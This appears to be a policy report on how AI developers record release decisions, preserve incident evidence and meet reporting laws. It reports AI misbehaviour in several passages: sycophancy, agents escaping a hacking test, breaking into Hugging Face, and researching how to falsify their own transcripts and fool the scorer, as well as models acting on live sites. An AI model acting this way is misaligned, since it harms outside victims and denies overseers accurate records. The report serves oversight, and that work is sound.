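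Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run without live users, generally looked good. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users on the old one. Users with the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each model before launch, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

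No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its published model guidelines discouraged the behaviour. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but this work was not yet part of the release process.

OpenAI had to weigh good test results against a few people's sense that something was wrong. It launched the update because the users who had tried it responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

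The good results were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI's A/B tests draw partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the training. A model that had learned to win approval would tend to do well on such a test whether or not its answers had improved. The testers' impressions were vague, but they didn't depend on those ratings, which was a reason to take them more seriously.

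The review shows what kinds of evidence OpenAI had and which way each pointed, but not how strong any of it was. OpenAI did not give the evaluation scores, the size or length of the A/B test, or the number of testers who were uneasy. "Slightly off" might summarise a passing remark or three pages of examples. The company did not say who made the decision or when. It described a choice between launching and withholding the update, but did not say whether anyone had proposed a smaller release or a short delay to write a sycophancy test. It also wrote that, "looking back", the testers had been hinting at something important. They may have been, but OpenAI wrote this when it already knew about the failure.

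OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, nine days old when the rollout began, would probably not have required a record of the decision to release. It covers incremental updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large jump in capability, and sycophancy is not one of the risks it tracks. In the review, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to block launches over behaviour problems even when the numbers looked good. It also concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch and, if that is right, routine updates need decision records too.

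### An illustrative record for that release

The table below is an illustration, not an OpenAI document. Plain text draws on OpenAI's review, and italics mark invented details. Only the last row contains anything staff learned after the launch.

| Entry | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release the GPT-4o update to all ChatGPT users from 24 April 2025. *Decided 23 April, 16:00. Model version 0422-b.* |
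| Authority | *Decided by A. Reyes, head of ChatGPT releases. Consulted: B. Lind (safety), C. Osei (model behaviour).* |
| Changes | New training signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings; changes to memory; fresher data. |
| Evidence | Offline evaluations generally good. Users in a small A/B test liked the new version. *Links: all evaluation logs, full A/B results, every tester's notes.* |
| Thresholds | *Pass all safety evaluations. Do at least as well as the current version in the A/B test. Both set on 1 April; both met.* |
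| Known gaps | We have no release test for sycophancy, although we have discussed the risk. *We used ratings in training and in the A/B test, so the test is not an independent check.* |
| Dissent | Some expert testers say the behaviour feels slightly off. *D. Marsh: "I can't say what is wrong yet. I would wait a week."* *Reyes: "The A/B result is clear, and we can roll back within a day."* |
| Alternatives rejected | *Wait a week and write a sycophancy test: would delay other fixes. Release to 5% of users first: A/B test judged sufficient. Drop the new rating signal: would mean retraining.* |
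| Conditions | *Marsh and two other testers keep using the model and report daily for a week.* |
| Withdrawal | *The on-call manager can restore the previous version without further approval if complaints about behaviour double, or if the testers identify a serious problem.* |
| Later additions | 27 April: changed the system prompt to reduce the behaviour. 28 April: began the return to the previous version. |

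A manager could have signed this record and released the update anyway. But the record would have shown in one place that experienced testers could not say what was wrong and that the company had no test for a problem it had already discussed. Together, these facts make a week's delay look more reasonable than either does alone. An investigator could also ask Reyes why being able to roll back within a day was enough, given how many people would use the model in the meantime.

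### Would the record become a formality?

People who fill in the same form for every release soon learn which answers get approval. They may write "no material gaps" out of habit, or because they expect a court to read it one day. Investigators could then be worse off than with no record, because the tidy document would mislead them.

Anthropic's experience suggests that the worry is reasonable. The lapses in its 2024 review included a set of evaluations finished three days late. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work. That change may have been sensible, but missed dates are much easier to find than poor reasoning, and a company can spend a lot of effort on them. The outside compliance review that Anthropic now commissions about once a year covers whether it followed its procedures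 and explicitly excludes whether its conclusions were sound, so a record that is complete but has no substance could pass.

A developer can ask each person consulted to write a line under their own name before the meeting, even if it is only "no objection", so that silence isn't counted as agreement. Signing an objection is risky for junior staff, who may hold back if their manager will read it. Anthropic lets employees report possible breaches of its policy anonymously. A developer could offer similar protection here by circulating a version that gives only the objector's role and keeping the name in a sealed copy. Fully anonymous dissent is less useful, because neither the decision-maker nor an investigator can ask the person what they meant.

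Linking a summary to the raw evidence makes it riskier to write a misleading one, because any reader with access can compare the two. In the GPT-4o case, with such a link, readers could have used the testers' notes to judge how serious their doubts were. But the author chooses what to link, so the record should also link to the full list of tests and open findings to let readers see what was left out.

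Recording each release decision would take little work compared with the testing. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch, and a page or two would have been enough for each. It also tests many smaller adjustments separately before combining them. These can share one record, as long as it covers the combined model, because that is where the April update failed.

Spot audits are probably the best protection against empty records. Someone outside the release team picks a few records at random, including some for routine updates, opens the links and talks to some of the people consulted. The sample can be small. If 8 of a year's 40 records are empty, an auditor who checks 5 at random has about a 69% chance of picking at least one of them. The auditor should also check whether the process ever changes anything. If 40 records in a row contain no objection, delay or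 added condition, the teams may be settling their problems before they fill in the form, or nobody may be taking it seriously. A few interviews would usually be enough to tell which.

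## Keeping records complete, unaltered and readable

A developer can write an honest, detailed record and still have nothing to show an inquiry if someone later deletes it, edits it or loses the means to read it. Computer security teams have good ways to guard against deletion and editing. These methods cost little for text files, but each covers only part of the problem, so a developer needs several together.

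### Hashes, hash chains and timestamps

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one comma gives a different one. If a developer computes the hash of a test log on the day of the test, an investigator can compute it again a year later and compare the two. A match shows that the log is unchanged, but not that it was accurate or complete to begin with. The hashes would still match if the original log had left out half the failures.

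A hash chain protects a series of entries. Software computes each entry's hash from its contents and the previous entry's hash, so changing one entry changes its own hash and every later one. In a toy example, a log records the number of failures in each day's safety tests. To get a day's hash, the software adds that day's failures to the previous day's hash, multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last three digits. Monday is the first entry, so it uses 0 as the previous hash.

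| Day | Failures | Hash | Failures after an edit | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | (0 + 2) × 37 = 74, so 074 | 2 | 074 |
| Tuesday | 7 | (74 + 7) × 37 = 2,997, so 997 | 0 | (74 + 0) × 37 = 2,738, so 738 |
| Wednesday | 1 | (997 + 1) × 37 = 36,926, so 926 | 1 | (738 + 1) × 37 = 27,343, so 343 |

If a manager changes Tuesday's 7 to 0 but leaves the stored hashes alone, anyone who recalculates Tuesday's hash will get 738, not the 997 in the log. If the manager also recomputes the hashes for Tuesday and Wednesday, the log will be consistent and nothing in it will reveal the edit. But its last hash will then be 343, so anyone outside the company who wrote down 926 on Wednesday evening will know the log has been changed.

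The chain offers little protection without that outside copy of the last hash. Without it, the manager could delete Wednesday's entry and present a two-day log ending in 997, which would pass every check.

The toy rule is also too simple to be safe. The manager could get back to 926 by changing Wednesday's figure to 260 as well, because 738 + 260 and 997 + 1 both make 998. Cryptographers design real hash functions so that nobody can find such a substitute in practice.

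If the team runs a test and never logs it, the chain stays intact, so checking the chain won't reveal the omission. An auditor can look for missing runs by comparing the log with a record the testers don't control, such as the bill for computing time.

A developer can show that a file existed by a certain time by sending its hash to an independent timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result. The service never sees the file, so this works even for secret material. A timestamped statement of purpose, for example, would have let outsiders check what OpenAI later said about its research model.

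A timestamp does not show that a file is the only record of a decision. An executive could timestamp two memos on the same day, one for a release and one against it, and later produce whichever looked better. If the company puts all its decision records into one chain and gives investigators the whole chain, they will find both.

### Copies and access logs

Hashes reveal tampering but can't undo it, so the developer also needs a copy that nobody can alter. Write-once storage lets people add and read files but blocks changes and deletions until a set date. Tidwell's *How to Set Up Your Reasoning Forensics Black Box* proposes keeping encrypted logs of an agent's reasoning in isolated write-once storage and opening them only for formal investigations or regulatory audits. Encrypted files can't be read if the key is lost, so someone outside the team should hold a spare key.

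Write-once storage shows that a file has not changed since it was stored, but staff still choose which files to store. Some services also let a senior administrator override the lock that prevents changes.

A copy held by a third party, such as an auditor or an escrow company, protects the records when the developer controls all the other copies. The custodian can confirm which files it received and when, but not what the developer held back. Few developers would hand over a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who stole them would have the model. The custodian can hold just the hash of the weights instead. If the weights file later disappears, investigators will at least know that it existed.

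An access log records which account opened, copied or tried to change a file, and when. Inspect does not record this, so the storage system has to. At OpenAI, an access log might show whether any of the leaders handling the 5 July alert had opened the team's notes from May, but not whether they had understood them. A log with no entries for those leaders would not prove that they didn't know what the notes said, since a colleague could have told them in a meeting.

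When evidence leaves the storage system, people have to continue this log by hand, recording who held each item and when. This record is called a chain of custody. NIST's *Incident Response*, a resource page from the US standards institute, points to guidance on chain of custody and on preserving digital evidence.

### Preservation orders

A preservation order is an instruction to stop deleting or changing anything that might matter to an inquiry. A company can give one to its own staff, and a court or regulator can impose one.

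Companies often wait for a lawsuit or an official request before preserving records, which is too late. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, a proposal on an online forum, sets "Preserve before interpreting" as the task for the first six hours, when staff may know only that something odd has happened. The company would then secure the evidence before settling on its own version of events.

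At OpenAI this would have meant an order to preserve records on 27 June, even though the on-call staff thought the run could continue. The main drawback of the order is that it takes up storage space, and the company can lift it if the alert turns out to be harmless. It therefore makes sense to let the person on call issue it alone, and to require someone outside the team to lift it.

An order to preserve logs, even if issued promptly, can't recover those already deleted under a short retention period. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, which Anthropic didn't detect until late September.

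A US Justice Department memo of 3 December 2026 tells prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its people and AI systems did, according to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026). Prosecutors should also ask whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. If the company agreed that its AI provider would store nothing ("zero data retention"), they should ask whether that was reasonable given the risks and whether the company kept other evidence. A business that chooses zero retention for privacy reasons therefore has good reason to keep its own logs.

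Orders can also cover too much. In May 2025, a federal court hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT outputs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy promises. The duty to keep new chats ended that September. After an incident in testing, an order can be much narrower, covering only the systems involved and the people who handled the alerts, over a period that starts well before the first alert.

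### What to freeze besides the logs

| Item | Why an inquiry needs it | How a company can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | To examine and rerun the exact model | The team keeps training and overwrites the checkpoint |
| Prompts | To see every instruction, including text that the software added | Someone edits a shared template |
| Tool versions | To know what the agent could do, and with which permissions | Tools update automatically |
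| Test environment | To find how the agent got out or fooled the scoring program | Engineers fix the flaw or delete the machines |
| Monitoring alerts | To see what staff could have noticed, including alerts they dismissed | The system clears closed alerts |
| Staff messages | To learn who knew what, and why they carried on | A chat program deletes old messages, or an employee leaves |

Investigators also need the monitoring software and its settings preserved unchanged. Otherwise, they can't tell whether there was no alert because nothing happened or because the software missed what happened.

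Some evidence lies outside the developer company. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited researchers who had found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website. A developer does not control such a site, and the owner may delete the posts at any time. The developer should copy the pages, timestamp the copies and ask the owner to keep the originals.

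Investigators still need the original transcript when they have a frozen copy of the model. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) warns that randomness in AI systems makes their behaviour hard to reproduce, which complicates the search for a root cause. Investigators may rerun the same model a hundred times without seeing the failure again.

### Stopping the harm and preserving the scene

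The fastest way to stop an agent is often to shut down the machine it runs on, but this can erase the machine's working memory, its temporary files and the list of its open connections. In October 2026 three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), issued voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. ("Super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for AI.) The guidance lists collecting evidence immediately before shutting down unwanted activity. It also recommends ways to terminate agents quickly and "single-use infrastructure", meaning machines that a team uses for one run and then discards. Both help with containment, but they can destroy evidence that nobody has copied.

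Responders should not leave an agent running while it attacks someone just to follow the order of that list. They can usually cut its network connection and cancel its passwords at once, then pause the machine, copy its memory and disk, and only then shut it down. A developer can build these steps into the stop button in advance, so that nobody has to remember them in an emergency. If pausing would take too long, responders should stop the harm even if they lose evidence.

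American air accident rules resolve the same conflict similarly. People may move wreckage to free the injured, protect the public or prevent further damage, but where possible they must first sketch, describe or photograph its original position. The equivalent for an AI incident is a short note of what responders stopped, in what order, and what they could not save.

Poor records can also lead to a bigger shutdown than necessary. The Japan AI Safety Institute says responders who can control a system but can't see the cause of a fault tend to take excessive measures. The American guidance calls for "shut down policies" from developers on when to take a model or test offline, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). It also recommends that executives be more involved in decisions to pause or restart.

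Restarting a system requires as much care as stopping it, because repairs also change the evidence. A team should copy the faulty environment before making repairs like OpenAI's in early July.

### Agents that can reach their own records

An AI agent with access to the right files might be able to edit the records of its own actions, which an aircraft can't do with its flight data. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had extensively researched how to falsify, edit or delete their own transcripts. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check whether they had solved the task in the intended way.

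A hash chain doesn't protect an entry that the agent can falsify before the software computes its hash, because the chain will then preserve the false version. The recorder therefore has to run on separate systems that the agent has no permission to change. Recording the same activity in two places also helps. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend sending any network traffic an agent needs through a monitored gateway. The gateway's log then provides a second record of the agent's connections, and if it didn't match the transcript, investigators would know to check further before relying on either.

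Another difficulty is that AI systems now do much of the monitoring. According to Johnson, METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test, because there is so much data. An alert, or the lack of one, may therefore result from a monitoring model's mistake, so the developer should keep the monitoring model's input as well as its output.

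### When written reasoning becomes harder to read

Much of what outsiders know about why the agents attacked Hugging Face comes from the agents' written reasoning, known as chain of thought. This evidence was never fully reliable, and future inquiries may have less of it because some new designs let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

An ordinary language model passes data through its processing layers once for each word, or part of a word, that it writes. In a design called recurrent depth, the data passes through some of the layers several times before the model writes the next word. The extra passes produce long lists of numbers, which people can't read directly.

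In early September 2026, reports that OpenAI's Astra model used recurrent depth alarmed some safety researchers. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company was committed to keeping its models' chain of thought interpretable (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*). Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report this sort of change.

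Blumenthal raised the same concern in a letter dated 9 September. He wrote that OpenAI had disclosed that Astra was "less monitorable", and that safety researchers, including some who had investigated the Hugging Face incident, had warned that the changes could make such investigations harder. He asked what OpenAI had done to assess the changes' effect on "oversight and record-keeping about the actions and reasoning" of its agents, and requested answers by 24 September. News coverage up to early December does not appear to mention a reply, though OpenAI may have answered privately.

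*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), which OpenAI published in November, measured monitorability indirectly, by testing how well a model reasons without writing its reasoning out and how far it can control what its written reasoning looks like. Better basic text prediction and some design changes improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over written reasoning. The researchers call the measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they grow more intelligent.

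If the developer keeps the frozen weights, it doesn't have to store all the numbers inside the model at each step. Investigators can recover them, apart from small rounding differences, by feeding a saved transcript back through the model word by word without letting it choose any new words. The developer still has to keep the complete text that the model saw, the software that ran it and, for a recurrent design, how many times the data went round the loop. So far, researchers can only partly interpret the numbers inside a model.

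The developer should also keep the raw reasoning wherever there is any, since customers often see only a summary.

### How far the flight-recorder comparison holds

An airliner carries two recorders. One stores measurements such as speed, altitude and control positions, and the other stores cockpit sound. An AI agent's log of actions resembles the first. Its written reasoning is a little like the second, except that developers may remove it if they find it inefficient, whereas pilots talk to each other however the aircraft is designed.

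Flight recorders have to survive the accident they record. The memory unit must withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100°C. The threats to AI logs are deletion and intruders, and a copy on separate systems protects the logs as the armoured case protects the memory unit. METR mentions that OpenAI's own infrastructure was also compromised, so logs kept there might have been at risk.

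A recorder that survives an accident can still overwrite the evidence. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound, and nobody cut its power in time after the landing, so investigators got nothing from it. Congress voted later that year to require recorders that keep 25 hours. AI developers also need to keep records for a long time by default and to make someone responsible for stopping deletion after an incident.

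Pilots can't edit a flight recorder, though they may be able to switch it off. Both recorders on a SilkAir jet stopped before it crashed in Indonesia in 1997, and American investigators thought someone had probably disconnected the voice recorder on purpose. An AI developer has far more control over its records than a flight crew does, because it designs the recorder, decides what to store and runs the system that stores it. Engineers can block an AI agent's access to its records, but an outside custodian is needed to stop the company from altering them.

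Tidwell's "black box" also differs from a flight recorder in that it would suspend an agent's privileges, for example if the agent's reasoning drifted more than 15% from its usual pattern. A flight recorder plays no part in flying the aircraft, and an AI recorder should probably be just as passive, because staff under pressure have a reason to switch off a recorder that can halt work.

The comparison with flight recorders is weakest on standards and legal force. Aviation rules require airliners to carry recorders and specify what they must store, so investigators know what to expect and can compare accidents. The American guidance on AI incidents is voluntary, and the Justice Department memo does not prescribe a method of keeping records. GovAI recommends that policymakers specify what data developers must preserve.

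## What the law requires developers to keep and report

Developers can choose not to keep most of the records described so far. The two main laws in force in December 2026, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, require developers of the most powerful models to document some of their safety work and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will require much the same from 1 January 2027. But none of the three clearly requires developers to keep transcripts of their tests, and the European and American laws define an incident differently. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU, but California officials said it fell below the state's reporting threshold.

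### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and another for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a university place. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that an AI agent does not automatically count as high-risk. The rules on general-purpose models therefore matter most for a company like OpenAI.

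The developer of a general-purpose model has to keep up-to-date technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The documentation has to include how the developer trained and tested the model and what the tests found. If the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", Article 55 also requires the developer to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

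Most of the detail is in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories promise to keep a description of their evaluations and the results for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment. By the time they release a model, they also send the AI Office a report explaining why they consider its risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has much the same wording. No American law comes as close to requiring a record of the decision to release a model.

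A description of a test contains much less information than its log, though. A signatory could describe ExploitGym in detail, report the model's score and delete every transcript.

Under Article 73 of the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must investigate after a serious incident, but it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. This resembles the rule on moving aircraft wreckage, but it gives limited protection because the provider does not have to wait for an answer or make a copy before altering the system. The rule will also apply to few systems for some time, since the EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some types and August 2028 for others.

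### California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025) covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish a report on each new model when they release it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. If a developer redacts part of a published document, it must keep the redacted text for five years.

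That record-keeping duty is narrower than the one in SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep records of their safety tests for as long as a model was available plus five years, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had a similar clause, but later amendments replaced most of that text with wording close to that of California's enacted law.

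According to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, California's law has no systematic way to verify that developers comply, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

| | EU: general-purpose models | EU: high-risk systems | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended |
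|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes, but the Code is voluntary | Main duties from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| What to document | Training, testing and results; under the Code, also key safety decisions | Technical documentation; automatic logs of the system's operation | Safety framework; report on each new model; summaries of risk from internal use | Close to California's |
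| How long to keep it | Under the Code, 10 years after the model goes on the market; incident records at least 5 years | Documentation 10 years; logs at least 6 months | Redacted text 5 years | Close to California's |
| What to report | Serious incidents | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
| How fast | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days at most; 10 for deaths; 2 for widespread breaches of rights or disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
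| To whom | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Authorities in the country where the incident happened | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, the police or another public safety body | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

An Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027 with a 72-hour deadline. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) states that Illinois and New York define an incident in essentially the same way as California.

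Nearly all of these deadlines run from when the developer discovers the incident or the model's part in it. A company with poor monitoring can therefore easily meet them, even if it reports long after the incident. Anthropic did not detect its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police for about two months, so a 15-day limit would have started only then.

### Why California and the EU treated the Hugging Face incident differently

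Under SB 53, any of the following is a "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
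- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to draw out such behaviour.

OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents, but nobody is known to have been hurt and there is no sign of damage on the scale of $1 billion. The remaining ground for reporting under SB 53 is deception. METR found that the agents aimed to fool the scorer and had researched how to falsify their own transcripts. ExploitGym tests hacking, so OpenAI could not easily argue that it had designed the test to draw out deception. It is harder to say whether the agents' behaviour showed a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe, which SB 53 leaves to judgement.

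The state said the incident did not meet the threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Fischer and Presta think no AI breakout so far has clearly met it. The decision seems defensible given the threshold's wording, though an official who gave more weight to the falsified transcripts could have decided otherwise.

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident would not clearly have covered the break-in either. It lists death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. But the European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, and the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious breaches. On this reading, breaking into another company's servers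 counts even if no one is hurt. In California, the same attack counts only if it leads to injury or vast damage, or if the deception behind it points to a much greater danger.

That difference explains why the incident was arguably reportable in the EU, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI had to report it. The Commission's guidance is not binding, as Fischer and Presta note, and it is disputed whether the Act's research exemption covers a model that never went on the market. OpenAI may have notified the AI Office because it thought the law required it, or because staying silent was riskier. If the Code applied, the company had until about 25 July to report, five days after its staff linked the agents to the break-in.

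Because the incident fell below the reporting threshold, California's emergency office had no right to an early account of it, but the state could still investigate and sue OpenAI. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, had to seek an account later, when the company had every reason to be guarded. He opened an investigation in September and had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena by early October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that he sued in November, saying that the company's lack of safeguards had led to the hack.

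Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53.

### The federal position

No US federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its agents have broken out of a test, but there is voluntary guidance, pressure from the White House and several bills.

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA defines an incident much more broadly than any of the state laws. In a "control incident", an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not outsiders are harmed. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of this but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it. If an attacker tricked the agent into acting, the agencies do not treat the agent's action as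 the main cause of a control incident, which separates ordinary hacking from failures of control.

The Hugging Face break-in clearly meets the definition. The unauthorised internet access that OpenAI's internal team noticed in May probably does too. A developer following the guidance would have had reason to treat that access as an incident, or at least a near miss, more than six weeks before the attack.

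According to Hoefer, the guidance also calls on developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, keep tamper-resistant logs and look for root causes. It then asks them to write an after-action report and strengthen their controls before they resume. It also asks them to tell the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly. This is close to what an inquiry needs, but a developer can ignore all of it without breaking the law.

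The White House has been more forceful. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice form it was supposed to use failed to load. The government's new Super Intelligence Force responded that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The task force plans to cover misuse by outsiders as well as failures of control. No reporting statute backs its demand for disclosure, although companies that want to stay on good terms with the government may treat it as an order.

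Several bills in Congress would write reporting into law. None of the three described here had been enacted by early December 2026.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill, copies much of SB 53 but changes the definition of a critical safety incident. In the text of 22 July, "loss of control" of a model counts as one even if it causes no death or injury. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but the Hugging Face break-in would very likely count. A developer would have to report to a new under secretary at the Commerce Department within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. If there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

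OpenAI's staff linked the agents to the break-in on 20 July, which under the "reasonable belief" test would have made the report due on 23 July. But a regulator could argue that OpenAI already had enough facts for a reasonable belief at the time of the 5 July alert, and would need the company's internal records to prove it.

The July text would also require a yearly outside audit of whether large developers follow their own safety frameworks. They would have to keep the full audit report for as long as they had a frontier model deployed, plus five years. The bill's reporting section does not require developers to preserve the logs of an incident. Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised version, so some of these details may have changed.

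Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), defines a safety incident as any event that materially increases the risk of an AI system endangering life, health, property or the environment. This definition covers many near misses, but reporting would be voluntary. Companies, researchers and civil society groups could report to NIST, which would look for causes and publish suitable cases in an anonymised database. The bill would shield the reports from public disclosure, and sending one would not waive a company's legal privilege.

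Representative Nathaniel Moran proposes mandatory reporting with a long list of triggers. According to his office's announcement, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about, for example, a model that tried to evade human oversight or resist being shut down. They would also have to report some dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to attack critical infrastructure, before any model had used them. Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious reports within 48 hours. Companies could file a short first report and add to it later.

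### What the reporting rules leave out

In its September brief, GovAI argued that the public had learned of recent incidents from developers, victims, independent researchers and government testers, even though several places already had reporting laws. It made seven recommendations, including a safe harbour for candid early reports and independent investigation of serious cases. Four of the gaps it identified directly concern records.

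Near misses are the most obvious gap. A compulsory near-miss report about the alert of 27 June could have reached a regulator two weeks before the break-in. Anyone writing it would have had to ask what else was known about the agents, which might have brought the May findings to the people who needed them. But on-call staff thought the run could continue, so they might have decided that there was nothing to report. The EU's Code mentions near misses only briefly, as background that a developer may include when reporting an actual serious incident.

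GovAI also wants reporting to cover training, evaluation and internal use. SB 53 already covers some of this, since an incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use. In the Hugging Face case, the law's severe-harm requirement was the larger obstacle to reporting. Internal use is a bigger problem in the EU, where the rules depend heavily on whether a model is on the market. A developer that only uses its strongest models internally could argue that it doesn't have to report incidents involving them to the AI Office.

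Existing data preservation rules mostly protect finished documents. OpenAI could have deleted its May transcripts within weeks without obviously breaching any of the rules in the table. A duty to preserve evidence that began only when an incident was reported would have come too late to save those transcripts, so the law would also need to set a minimum period for keeping test logs. NIST has begun to consider the technical side. Its November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), listed monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work after a workshop with more than 400 participants.

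The follow-up requirements are also weak. A report under SB 53 needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use, but not a plan to fix the problem. The Code asks for more, including a root cause analysis, the developer's corrective measures and further reports until the incident is resolved. But GovAI points out that the EU does not require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with one another. Other companies running similar tests could therefore repeat a mistake that a regulator already knows about.

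None of these rules ensures that the victim of an attack hears about it promptly. When OpenAI found that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox, as Fischer and Presta describe. The company later apologised and said it should have shared early findings before finishing its investigation.

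### The case against wider duties

Companies would have to pay staff to write the reports, and agencies would have to pay people to read them. The expense is minor for developers that spend billions of dollars a year. A more serious problem is that the engineers who best understand an incident are usually the ones trying to stop it, and a 72-hour deadline could take them away from that work. The first report should therefore be short, and the developer should be free to correct it.

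Over-reporting is harder to deal with. If a developer carried out 10,000 test runs a week and had to report every attempt to get round a rule, it could easily send the government a thousand reports a week at the cheating rates UK AISI found. Officials would struggle to find the few that mattered. California's current law is narrow, but even so, Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* (2026) lists how to triage incident information among the choices the state still has to get right.

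Raising the threshold is one answer, but it also excludes the most informative near misses. Developers could instead report serious incidents within days and near misses in a quarterly summary, much as they already do in California for risks from internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which examines nine cases from safety-critical industries, considers how voluntary channels can work alongside compulsory thresholds. A voluntary channel would probably bring in fewer near-miss reports, but a larger share of them might be worth reading.

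The reports also need protection. A useful account of how an agent escaped is close to instructions for repeating the escape, and a government database of such accounts from every major developer would attract spies and criminals. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act would limit access to officials with a specific need to see them. Neither measure would stop a capable intruder. Sending the government only a summary and leaving the transcripts and working attacks in sealed storage would be safer.

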